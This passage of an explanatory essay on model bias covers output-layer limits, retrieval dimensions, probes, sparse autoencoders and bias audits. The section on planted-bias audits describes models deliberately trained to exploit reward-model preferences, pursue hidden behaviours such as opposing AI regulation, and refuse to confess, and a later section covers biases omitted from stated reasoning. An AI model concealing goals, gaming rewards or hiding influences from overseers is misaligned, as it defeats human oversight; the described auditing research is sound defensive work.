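But correcting a bias that comes from the architecture doesn't always require a new architecture. The employer could run the comparison several times in random orders and average the results. Chowdhury also describes a 2024 study in which Hsieh and colleagues estimated the part of a model's attention that depends only on position. Subtracting that part improved the model's use of the middle of the text. Such corrections count against Boisnard's claim about correction if that claim extends to every bias that training data can't explain.

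### Words that can never come first

A language model's last layer can make it impossible for the model to rank some words as the most likely next word. The model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, h, and has a vector for each word in its vocabulary. A word's score is the dot product of its vector with h, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Imagine a model with only four words and two dimensions. "Red" is at (0, 2), "green" at (−2, −1) and "blue" at (2, −1), which makes a triangle. "Grey" is inside it, at (0, 0.5). This position is a weighted average of the corners: half of red, a quarter of green and a quarter of blue. Grey's score is therefore always the same weighted average of the other three scores:

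score(grey) = ½ score(red) + ¼ score(green) + ¼ score(blue)

An average can't be greater than the largest number in it, so grey's score can never be higher than all three of the others. If h is (0, 1), for example, red scores 2, grey 0.5, and green and blue −1 each. The highest probability that grey can reach for any h is about 26 per cent, and red then has about 37 per cent. Unless training moved the vectors, the model couldn't give "grey" as its top answer even if every sentence in the training data ended with that word.

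*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proves this for any number of words and dimensions. The triangle generalizes to the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the word vectors. A word inside the hull always has a lower probability than at least one word on its boundary, unless all the scores are equal.

The proof assumes that the layer has no bias terms. These are constants that the model adds to each word's score, and they have nothing to do with unfairness. In the example, adding 1 to grey's score would put it first whenever h is close to zero. Demeter and colleagues found that these terms were small in the models they tested.

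They trained small language models on Wikipedia text and used an approximate method to find words inside the hull. In one type of model with 100 dimensions, the 500 interior words with the highest peak probabilities had an average peak probability of 8.6 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent for the corresponding 500 words outside the interior group. With 200 dimensions, the figure for interior words was 40 per cent, so the problem shrinks as dimensions are added.

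Unreachable tokens are rare in larger models. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test for them that allows for bias terms and applied it to 150 public models. They found unreachable tokens in 13, all of them translation models, and most of these tokens were rare or meaningless fragments. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports none in two other language models.

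Even when a model can rank any word first, it may be unable to produce every ranking of the words. Four words can be ranked in 24 ways, but Grivas and colleagues show that a model with two dimensions and no bias terms can produce only 12 of these rankings.

Both the data and the architecture contribute to this bias. The number of dimensions and the form of the last layer make unreachable words possible, but training determines which words end up inside the hull. Demeter and colleagues note that rare words often have short vectors, which makes them more likely to be inside. A rare surname could therefore go from unlikely to impossible, even though its frequency in the data justifies only a low probability.

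### Sets of documents that a search cannot return

The number of dimensions also limits what a search engine can find. Suppose a museum visitor wants all the African masks and the Picassos influenced by them, and nothing else. The search can return that set only if some query vector lies closer to all of those works than to any other work in the collection.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions a search engine needs if every possible set of k documents, from a collection of n, should be the result of some query. They require a clear gap of 2γ between the scores of the right documents and the rest. Two queries that return different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, and a space with d dimensions has room for only so many vectors at that distance. The number of possible sets, written C(n, k), must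 therefore satisfy

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, or d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

A collection of 100 documents contains 4,950 pairs. With γ = 0.1, the formula gives 8.51/2.40, or about 3.5, so the search engine needs at least four dimensions. For sets of ten from a million documents, it needs at least 52 dimensions, and for sets of 100, at least 425. Weller and colleagues point out that such numbers approach or exceed the number of dimensions that large search engines use.

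Later work makes this limit look less severe. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, show that the largest possible γ for all sets of size k is about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions there are. For k = 100 that is 0.05, so no model could achieve the 0.1 that Weller and colleagues assume. They also prove that the number of dimensions needed to nearly reach this maximum grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. If γ can be tiny, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough. Five dimensions could then separate every pair of documents (k = 2) from the rest of a collection of any size, although a tiny error in an embedding might change the result.

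Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles of people and questions such as who likes a certain food. Each question has two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the right answers among their first 100 results. They also failed on a version with only 46 profiles. A shortage of dimensions can't explain that failure, because 12 are enough to solve the smaller version and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two other studies that reached the same conclusion, and reports that search models often perform far below what their document embeddings allow.

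*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that for certain patterns of relevance, the number of dimensions must grow exponentially if the model represents each document with a single vector. But Weller and colleagues can't say in advance which kinds of sets a given model will miss, so their proof doesn't show that any group of people or works is at a disadvantage.

When Bangachev and colleagues optimised embeddings directly, the sigmoid loss that SigLIP uses separated the right documents from the wrong ones in far fewer dimensions than a softmax loss like CLIP's. The two losses therefore produced different geometries from the same relevance data and with the same number of dimensions. This makes it more plausible that SigLIP's loss contributed to its different ranking of the artworks in Boisnard's comparison, but the experiment used abstract patterns of relevance, so it can't show an effect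 on masks.

### When training exaggerates a pattern

The gender gap in Stable Diffusion's pictures shrank when Seshadri and colleagues compared them with the right captions, but models can also exaggerate a pattern because of their training objective. Suppose a program has to sort blurred photographs of 100 engineers and 100 nurses. Seventy of the engineers and 30 of the nurses are men. The program can recognise gender but can't make out any sign of the person's job. Its most accurate strategy is to call every man an engineer and every woman a nurse, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Men then make up 100 per cent of the people it labels as engineers, compared with 70 per cent of the engineers in the data.

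*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found this kind of exaggeration mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the category the program had to predict. The amount of exaggeration also varied with the model's accuracy, size and overconfidence, and with the amount of training data. It could change greatly during training, so two developers using the same data could get different amounts of bias by stopping training at different times.

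*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) predicts that training can create a bias even when the groups are the same size and no misleading correlation links group and label. In the theory, a model with more parameters than training examples increasingly amplifies bias as training continues, up to a limit, while a model with fewer parameters reduces it. Stopping training early or strongly penalising large weights prevents both effects.

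In the example of the blurred photographs, the data show the direction of the bias but not its size. An auditor who counts 70 per cent men among the engineers would expect a lean towards men. To predict that the lean would reach 100 per cent, the auditor would also need to know how hard the photographs are to classify.

### Compression after training

A bias can also change after training. Engineers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. With four bits per weight, for example, each stored number can take only 16 values.

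*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) tested 50 compressed language models on 13 collections of questions about bias. Overall bias scores didn't change, but up to 21 per cent of the answers switched from biased to unbiased or the reverse. Answers the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to switch than confident ones. This makes sense because a small rounding error can reverse a choice between two answers with probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent.

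If ten answers become biased and ten others become unbiased, the total stays the same, even though the changes may affect different people. Bias worsened by up to 18.6 per cent for some groups and improved by up to 14.1 per cent for others. These are the largest changes among many models and groups, so chance probably explains part of them. An earlier study, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), found that compression generally left the pattern across groups consistent with the original model and didn't widen the gaps.

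Both studies show that compression need not make a model more biased on average, but their results differ on how often it shifts bias from one group to another. Because the effects varied unpredictably between model families in the 2026 study, a company that compresses a model after auditing it should repeat the audit.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is the closest match to Boisnard's description of a pattern with no visible source in the data. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on what remains. In a version of this experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student chose cats in 91.1 per cent of its answers, up from 3.1 per cent before training. A student trained on numbers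 from an ordinary teacher chose cats in 2.9 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on. It also usually weakened or disappeared when the instructions at the start of the prompt changed. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found the effect even after training all the weights, when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by altering its internal activations. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. As of November 2026, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* describes the effect as strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, with decent evidence that it can also occur between different models.

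The preference does come from the data, even though no one reading the numbers would notice it. Nief and colleagues recount an experiment in which Schrodi and colleagues excluded from training the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions, and the effect disappeared. A search for the word "cat" would find nothing, but someone with access to both models could still trace the bias indirectly.

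### Why architecture seemed not to matter in CLIP

In Ghate's comparison of 131 CLIP models, no architecture family had a significant effect. This seems to conflict with these results, but the studies varied different things. Dooley and colleagues kept the photographs the same, so any variation had to come from the design, the training settings or chance. In Ghate's comparison the datasets varied too, and the differences between them were large enough to make any effect of architecture look small. The architectures in that comparison were also all variations on CLIP's basic plan.

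The studies also measured different kinds of bias. Ghate used association tests, while Dooley and colleagues tested whether a model misidentifies people of one gender more often. A network could misidentify women twice as often as men without placing women any closer to unpleasant words. The two kinds of bias also relate differently to performance. Ghate found that association bias was often correlated with performance on other tasks, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, while Dooley and colleagues found only a weak link between error and disparity.

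Boisnard's political axis measures associations, so Ghate's result is the better guide to why the African masks scored low, and it suggests that the cause is the data. Boisnard could test this by running his artworks through all eight of OpenAI's original CLIP models, which were trained on the same data with the same objective but use two types of image encoder. If the masks ranked low in every model, architecture would probably not explain their low scores in OpenAI CLIP. If they ranked low with one type of encoder and high with the other, he would have his first direct evidence that architecture matters.

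## How are biases inside representations found?

Researchers can look for a bias inside a model by comparing distances between its embeddings, training small classifiers on its internal representations, or splitting those representations into features that a person can inspect. None of these methods needs a second model for comparison. But most find only what the investigator thought to look for, and a bias inside a model doesn't always affect what the model does.

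### Association tests

An association test needs four sets of words or images: two groups to compare, X and Y, and two sets of attributes, A and B. For example, X could be flowers, Y insects, A pleasant words and B unpleasant words. Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced the test for word embeddings in 2017, modelling it on a psychological test of people's implicit associations. In the version that Ghate ran on 131 CLIP models, each flower or insect w gets a score

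s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with A − mean cosine of w with B.

A semantic-axis score is the same calculation with one description at each end. The effect size is

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

Suppose "rose" scores 0.10, "tulip" 0.06, "moth" 0.02 and "wasp" −0.02. The flowers average 0.08 and the insects 0, so the difference is 0.08. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.045, gives d = 1.79. The maximum for groups of equal size is 2.

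Dividing all four scores by ten would leave d unchanged, so a large d means that the groups barely overlap, not that they are far apart. Adding the same number to every score would not change d either. The test therefore avoids the two main problems with Boisnard's percentages, which are the arbitrary cutoff at zero and the models' different scales. Boisnard could put African masks in X, European carnival masks in Y and the two ends of his political axis in A and B, and then compare d across models.

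To check whether chance could explain a result, the investigator reshuffles the words between X and Y and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original. Our four words can be assigned to the two groups in six ways, and only the original grouping gives a difference as large as 0.08. The p-value is 1/6, so with so few words, even a d of 1.79 could easily be due to chance.

A positive result shows that X lies closer to A than Y does for these lists. The choice of lists affects the results. When Ghate replaced the pleasant and unpleasant examples with ones that people had rated, the variance of the text-only results fell by 34 per cent. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also advises caution, citing a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the version of the test for word embeddings systematically overestimates bias.

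*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presents a program that generates association tests from a list of names, so the investigator doesn't have to write the tests' word lists or specify which biases to look for. On three public word embeddings, it produced tests that captured racial, gender, religious and age biases, and crowd workers confirmed that most of these matched human stereotypes. Such a program might find a bias against certain Indian surnames that an American expert would not think to test for. It needs only one embedding, so at least in this case the investigator can find unspecified biases without comparing models.

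### Encoded or used?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. To probe for smiling, a researcher runs labelled portraits through the model and records the activations h for each. The probe learns weights w and a constant b, and predicts a smile whenever w·h + b is above zero. If it does well on new portraits, the activations contain information about smiling.

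A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model represents each portrait with two numbers, one for smiling and one for wearing a hard hat, and computes its "engineer" score by doubling the hard-hat number. A probe could detect smiles perfectly, even though smiling has no effect on the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that such information can be left over from earlier processing. Likewise, Dooley and colleagues could read gender from their face-recognition networks, but this did not show that the networks relied on gender to identify people.

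To test whether a network uses a property, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. In the example, setting the hard-hat number to zero changes the "engineer" score, but setting the smile number to zero does not. Real networks usually spread a property over many numbers, so researchers train a probe for the property, subtract the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction, and repeat with new probes.

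*Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes an experiment that removed grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from a model's representations. Even when probes could read a property well, removing it didn't necessarily make the model much worse at its original task. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared probes with interventions on the same network. The probes found information in nearly every location about how two noun phrases were related, but the interventions showed that this information affected the output in only a few locations.

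Interventions can also give misleading results. According to *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), earlier studies found that models could sometimes still recover a property researchers thought they had removed. In other cases, most of the effect came from accidental damage to related properties. If removing "smiling" also removed some information about age, a change in the "engineer" score could be due to the lost age information.

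### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only a property that someone has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features for people to interpret afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that takes in an activation and calculates a strength for each of many possible features, setting most strengths to zero. It rebuilds the activation by multiplying each remaining feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activation while limiting each activation to a few features.

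Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the autoencoder has learned three features: "portrait" at (1, 0), "mask" at (0, 1) and "political" at (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) as 1.2 × portrait + 1.6 × mask, or as 2 × political. The rule that few features should be active favours the second description. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and check the label by strengthening or weakening the feature to see how the output changes.

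The example also shows why the label may be wrong. Both descriptions fit the activation exactly, and the network may not use the shorter one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. On real activations, versions with partly random features scored about as well as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour).

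The features also depend on the random start of training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30 per cent recur when the same autoencoder is retrained from a different start. It also cites work in which ordinary probes outperformed probes built on autoencoder features, including when data were scarce or labels unreliable. A plain probe is therefore usually the better choice for a bias that researchers can already name. An autoencoder is more useful for suggesting biases that nobody has named, which researchers then need to confirm in other ways.

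### Comparing models feature by feature

"Model diffing" means comparing two models' internal representations to find out how they differ. One tool for this is a crosscoder, which works like a sparse autoencoder but learns a single list of features for both models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) changed the design so that some features could help rebuild only one model's activations. They trained this version on 100 million pairs of activations from two language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

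The researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party among those reserved for Qwen. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen produce something like propaganda, while weakening it led to a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. On 30 prompts for each feature, these changes strongly affected the feature's own model and had almost no effect on the other.

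The researchers gave the crosscoder no political labels, but earlier work had led them to expect ideological features, and they searched the automatically generated descriptions for anything concerning. A better example of an unexpected discovery came from a comparison of two other models, which found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

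Most of the features that the method assigned to one model were false alarms, which did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied across five training runs with different settings or random starts. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four. Jiralerspong and Bricken regard the method as a first screening that other tests should follow.

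This is a more careful version of Boisnard's contrastive analysis. The investigator doesn't have to choose the words at the ends of an axis, so the choice of words can't affect the result. Applied to OpenAI CLIP and SigLIP, it might show whether either model has a feature that responds to African masks and political art together, but it would not show where the feature came from.

### Audits with a planted bias

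Researchers can test an audit by planting a bias in a model and seeing whether investigators find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the supposed preferences of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. They taught it 52 false beliefs about these preferences, for example that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, and trained it to hide what it was doing. Three of four teams of investigators discovered the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

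*Diff Mining* (2026) later examined a model with the same 52 beliefs by comparing the scores that models give to possible next words. The words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the beliefs. "AI" also ranked highly, which pointed to the common theme. This kind of comparison is easiest when the investigator has a version of the model from before the bias was planted, but no such version exists if the bias formed during the original training.

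Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which made audits of Marks and colleagues' model repeatable. Sheshadri and colleagues used their own AI agent to extend this approach to a larger and more varied set of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

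| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many opening words that the model had to continue as its answer | 51.6% |
| A way to steer the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the model. Tools that examine or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained harder not to confess. Sparse autoencoders rarely helped. In one model, they helped the agent find opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1, because features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask the right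 questions.

We can learn little about false alarms from these rates, because every model had a planted behaviour and an agent that made nine false accusations and one correct one counted as fully successful. If ten independent guesses each had a 5 per cent chance of matching the hidden behaviour, about 40 per cent of audits would succeed by luck. We don't know the real chance of a lucky match, but testing the agent on models with no planted behaviour would show how often it accuses them anyway. False alarms could arise, for instance, because steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have.

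A planted bias is also not emergent in Boisnard's sense, because someone put it there. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A bias that formed gradually from millions of captions could be harder to find.

### Biases that models do not mention

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may leave out something that influenced the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automatic search for such omissions. They tested seven models on hiring, loan applications and university admissions.

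A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision, such as religion or formal writing. For each attribute, the program makes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes or reverses it. The program submits both and counts the cases in which the decision changes. It drops the attribute if the model gives that attribute as a reason in more than 30 per cent of those cases.

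Suppose that changing a sentence about the applicant's religion changes 100 of 2,500 loan decisions. In 70 cases, the application is approved only in the version with a minority religion, and in 30 only in the other version. If religion made no difference, the split would be close to 50–50, and one as uneven as 70–30 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The effect on the approval rate is (70 − 30)/2,500, or 1.6 percentage points.

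In the real test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. All the significant gender biases in the main results favoured women, and the racial biases favoured minority applicants. The search also found biases involving attributes that earlier manual studies had not covered. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description did not mention languages, and two versions of Gemma 3 favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

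Arcuschin and colleagues measured the search's success rate by instructing one model to be biased in 80 test cases. They told it to keep the bias out of its reasoning in half of the cases and to state the bias in the other half. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85 per cent) and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones.

To limit false alarms, the program divides the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of attributes it tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a run below about 5 per cent. This doesn't protect against badly made pairs. If changing a name from "Neil" to "Neila" also makes an application look odd, the oddness itself may change the model's output. A second language model removed 42 per cent of the suggested attributes because of such problems, but it could have missed some. For a third of the reported biases, the 95 per cent confidence interval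 for the effect size included zero, so their size is very uncertain.

The search works on one model at a time and needs no access to its activations. It uses "bias" in a descriptive sense, close to Johnson's functional account, and leaves people to judge whether an effect is unfair. It can miss any bias that the suggesting model doesn't suggest. For example, it would find a link between stern faces and engineers only if "stern face" were on the list.

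### Do internal measures predict behaviour?

Bias measured in word embeddings has mostly not predicted bias in the programs that use them. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) used embeddings in programs that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. They made the embeddings more or less biased by removing sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. For each version, they ran an association test on the embeddings and measured how much the finished program's performance differed between groups.

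The experiments showed no relationship between association test scores and bias in the program using the embeddings that held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. In some cases, a lower score on the association test went with more bias in the program. The clearest positive result was for pronouns with word2vec embeddings. The association test and the task both used common career words, so moving "she" closer to "farmer" directly helped the program recognise that a farmer could be a woman.

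Part of the problem was a mismatch between the words in the two tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with association tests built from the words in each task. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronouns, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even with an association score of zero, the pronoun program's accuracy score differed by about 0.1 between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and those that contradict them. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found, conversely, that a strong correlation between an internal measure and behaviour disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the researchers took the internal measure on a different dataset.

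Image search gives a very different result. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested two CLIP models and a related model, BLIP-2. In one experiment, they measured how much closer the model placed each portrait to 25 very pleasant words than to 25 very unpleasant ones. For each portrait, they then had the model retrieve the 500 best-matching words from about 20,000 and averaged people's pleasantness ratings for those words. Across 114 analyses of this general kind, the average rank correlation between the internal measure and the search results was 0.83.

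This correlation is less surprising than it sounds, because the test and the search use the same cosines. If a portrait lies close to "happy" and "joyful", the search is likely to return those words and others like them. But using the same cosines doesn't guarantee a strong correlation. It was only 0.51 for descriptions of Asian men when BLIP-2 searched for pictures. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully establish that the internal bias causes the biased results.

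The two findings are therefore compatible. An image search produces its output directly from the embeddings. In a hate-speech detector, another network learns from its own labelled examples which parts of the embeddings to use, and it can ignore a bias or add a new one.

Even for image search, Boisnard's scores are an imperfect predictor of how images rank. A search for "political engaged" ranks images by their cosine with that phrase alone, while his score also subtracts the cosine with "apolitical neutral". A mask fairly close to both descriptions would have a low score but could still appear near the top of the results.

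Large language models can also contain an association that has little effect on their decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight models to estimate the social status of people with various Chilean surnames. Seven gave significantly higher estimates for elite surnames than for common ones. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the gap was 62 points out of 100. The models then rated applications for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid that were identical except for the surname. In five models, including Gemini, any effect of an elite surname was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

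Across the eight models, the correlation between the association and the decisions was 0.20, but with so few models, the true value could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. Abdullah X also measured the associations by asking questions rather than examining embeddings. The applications contained plenty of relevant evidence, and a surname might matter more when a model has little other evidence.

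### When the background affects the score

A test for gender bias can pick up other differences between pictures of women and men. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four widely used collections of photographs. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture correctly predicted the person's gender 71 to 81 per cent of the time, so a model that seems to respond to gender could be responding to objects such as handbags or tools.

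The researchers then altered the pictures without changing how the person's gender appeared. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed the measured bias by an average of 16.6 per cent in one CLIP model and 20.1 per cent in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images. Across all the alterations, the largest changes were 43 per cent for models like CLIP and 175 per cent for models that generate text.

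These are relative changes, so they look largest when the original bias is small. If a model answers "yes" two percentage points more often for men and the gap grows to 5.5 points, the measured bias has risen by 175 per cent. The researchers left out cases in which the original gap was almost zero, but a large percentage increase can still reflect a modest difference.

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed most of this problem by editing only the faces. They made 480 versions of 48 photographs of people at work, varying race and gender but keeping the clothes, pose and background the same. Differences between groups persisted in all five models they tested. Models tended to pick men as earning more and women as safer to approach, so the direction of the differences depended on the question.

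Background could also affect the political scores of the African masks. Museums often photograph masks alone against a plain backdrop, while a painting fills the whole frame. Boisnard could test this by pasting each mask onto several backgrounds and checking whether its score changed.

### When safety training hides a bias

Companies train many models to refuse questions that invite stereotypes, which can make it impossible to measure a bias by asking directly. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, sampled prompts from four older tests, which ask, for example, whether the person in a picture is a CEO or a secretary. GPT-5 refused 49 to 97 per cent of the prompts, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100 per cent.

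The researchers avoided this by attaching a portrait as the user's own photograph and asking for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. No model refused. Characters were more often mechanics in stories for male users and nurses in stories for female users. If the models had ignored the user's gender when choosing a character's job, each job would have appeared equally often for men and women.

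The researchers report bias in all 20 models they tested. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gender score for stories was 14.5 for GPT-5 and 48.0 for the most biased open model. A score above zero doesn't prove bias by itself, because the scale has no negative values and chance differences between two sets of 500 stories also push the score up. But chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between these two models, since both wrote the same number of stories.

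The surname results in Abdullah X's study show the same kind of concealment in text. When the models could answer that a surname was not enough to judge someone's status, four of the eight always chose that answer. When they had to give numbers, three of those four rated the elite surnames significantly higher than the common ones.

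## When does finding nothing mean that there is no bias?

An audit that finds nothing is evidence against a bias only if it would probably have found the bias had it existed. Many audits are too small for that, or test for the wrong attribute. Comparing models, as Boisnard does, also can't reveal a bias that all the models share.

### Why one probe can score 1.00, 0.70 or 0.55

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) analyses probes that read an attribute such as gender from a language model's activations. In one example, an auditor's probe perfectly separates sentences like "He is a doctor" from sentences like "She is a doctor". On ordinary texts, most of which don't mention gender, the same kind of probe on the same model scores 0.70. On a smaller sample with fewer mentions, it scores 0.55, which is hard to tell from guessing.

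These scores are AUCs (short for "area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen text about a man as more male than a randomly chosen text about a woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Hai and Li derive the highest possible AUC from two quantities. The purity, α, is the share of texts that carry a demographic marker, such as "he" or "Muslim". The separation, s, is the distance between the average activations of the two marked groups, in units of the spread within each group. The remaining texts also have a label, such as the gender of the person described, but contain no clue to it. Hai and Li assume that these neutral texts lie midway between the two groups on average. The highest possible AUC is then

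AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below x.

The three terms cover the three possible kinds of pair. The probability that both texts carry a marker is α². Their scores are s apart on average, and the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the probe orders them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). The probability that only one text carries a marker is 2α(1 − α). The average gap is then s/2, because a neutral text scores, on average, halfway between the two kinds of marked text. The probability that neither text carries a marker is (1 − α)², and in that case the probe is right half the time by chance.

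When s is large, both values of Φ are almost 1. If 30 per cent of the texts carry a marker, the ceiling is 0.755:

| Texts with a marker | Probability | Chance of the right order | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| One | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Neither | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.245 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.755 |

A much weaker signal can produce nearly the same score. If every text carries a marker but s is only 1, the AUC is Φ(0.71), or 0.76. An auditor who knows only the score can't tell a model that separates the groups completely from one that separates them only weakly.

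Hai and Li tested the formula on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT and on Qwen2.5-7B, with probes for gender, race, religion and age. When every text carried a marker, all 24 combinations of model and attribute scored 1.000. At a purity of 30 per cent, with 300 texts, the scores were between 0.67 and 0.73. Hai and Li attribute the shortfall from 0.755 to the limited number of texts used to train the probes. They also used each model's s, measured only on marked texts, to predict its AUC at nine levels of purity. The median error was 0.015 and the largest was 0.048.

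We can learn little about the models from the perfect scores, because any s above about 4 gives an AUC of at least 0.997. The value of s was about 40 for age in the largest GPT-2 and about 8 for gender in Qwen, but both had an AUC of 1.000. It also depended on the wording. When another language model paraphrased the template sentences, s fell by about half, and for gender in Qwen it fell from 8.3 to 2.8.

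Under Hai and Li's assumptions, the formula's ceiling applies to every possible classifier, however flexible, because none can find a clue that a text doesn't contain. On the real models, two nonlinear classifiers usually did worse than the linear probe because they needed more data.

### The smallest share an audit can detect

A probe that has learned nothing will sometimes have an AUC above 0.5 by chance. On n new texts, half from each group, its AUC has a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate therefore requires an AUC of at least 0.5 + 1.645/√(3n).

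For large s and small α, the highest possible AUC is roughly 0.5 + α. The smallest detectable share of marked texts is therefore about

α = 1.645/√(3n).

The detection limit is markers in 5.5 per cent of texts (1.645/30) for an audit of 300 texts, and in 3 per cent for an audit of 1,000. At these limits, even an ideal probe would miss the signal half the time. To find it 80 per cent of the time, an audit of 300 texts would need markers in 8 to 9 per cent of them. On artificial data, trained probes needed about 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical share.

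Halving the detectable share takes four times as many texts, so an auditor would need about 9,000 to have an even chance of detecting markers in 1 per cent of them. Subtle differences are harder to detect. If s is 1, the limit for 300 texts rises from 5.5 to about 20 per cent. The stern-face link with "engineer" might be this subtle, since no single word in a caption reveals it.

Hai and Li recommend choosing the smallest effect that matters before the audit and calculating how many texts are needed to detect it. An auditor with fewer texts should report the audit as "underpowered". With enough texts, a null result supports only the conclusion that the model has no linear signal of at least that size at that purity. The audit of the Metropolitan Museum's collection similarly reported how large a gap its tests could rule out.

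### When the representations are curved

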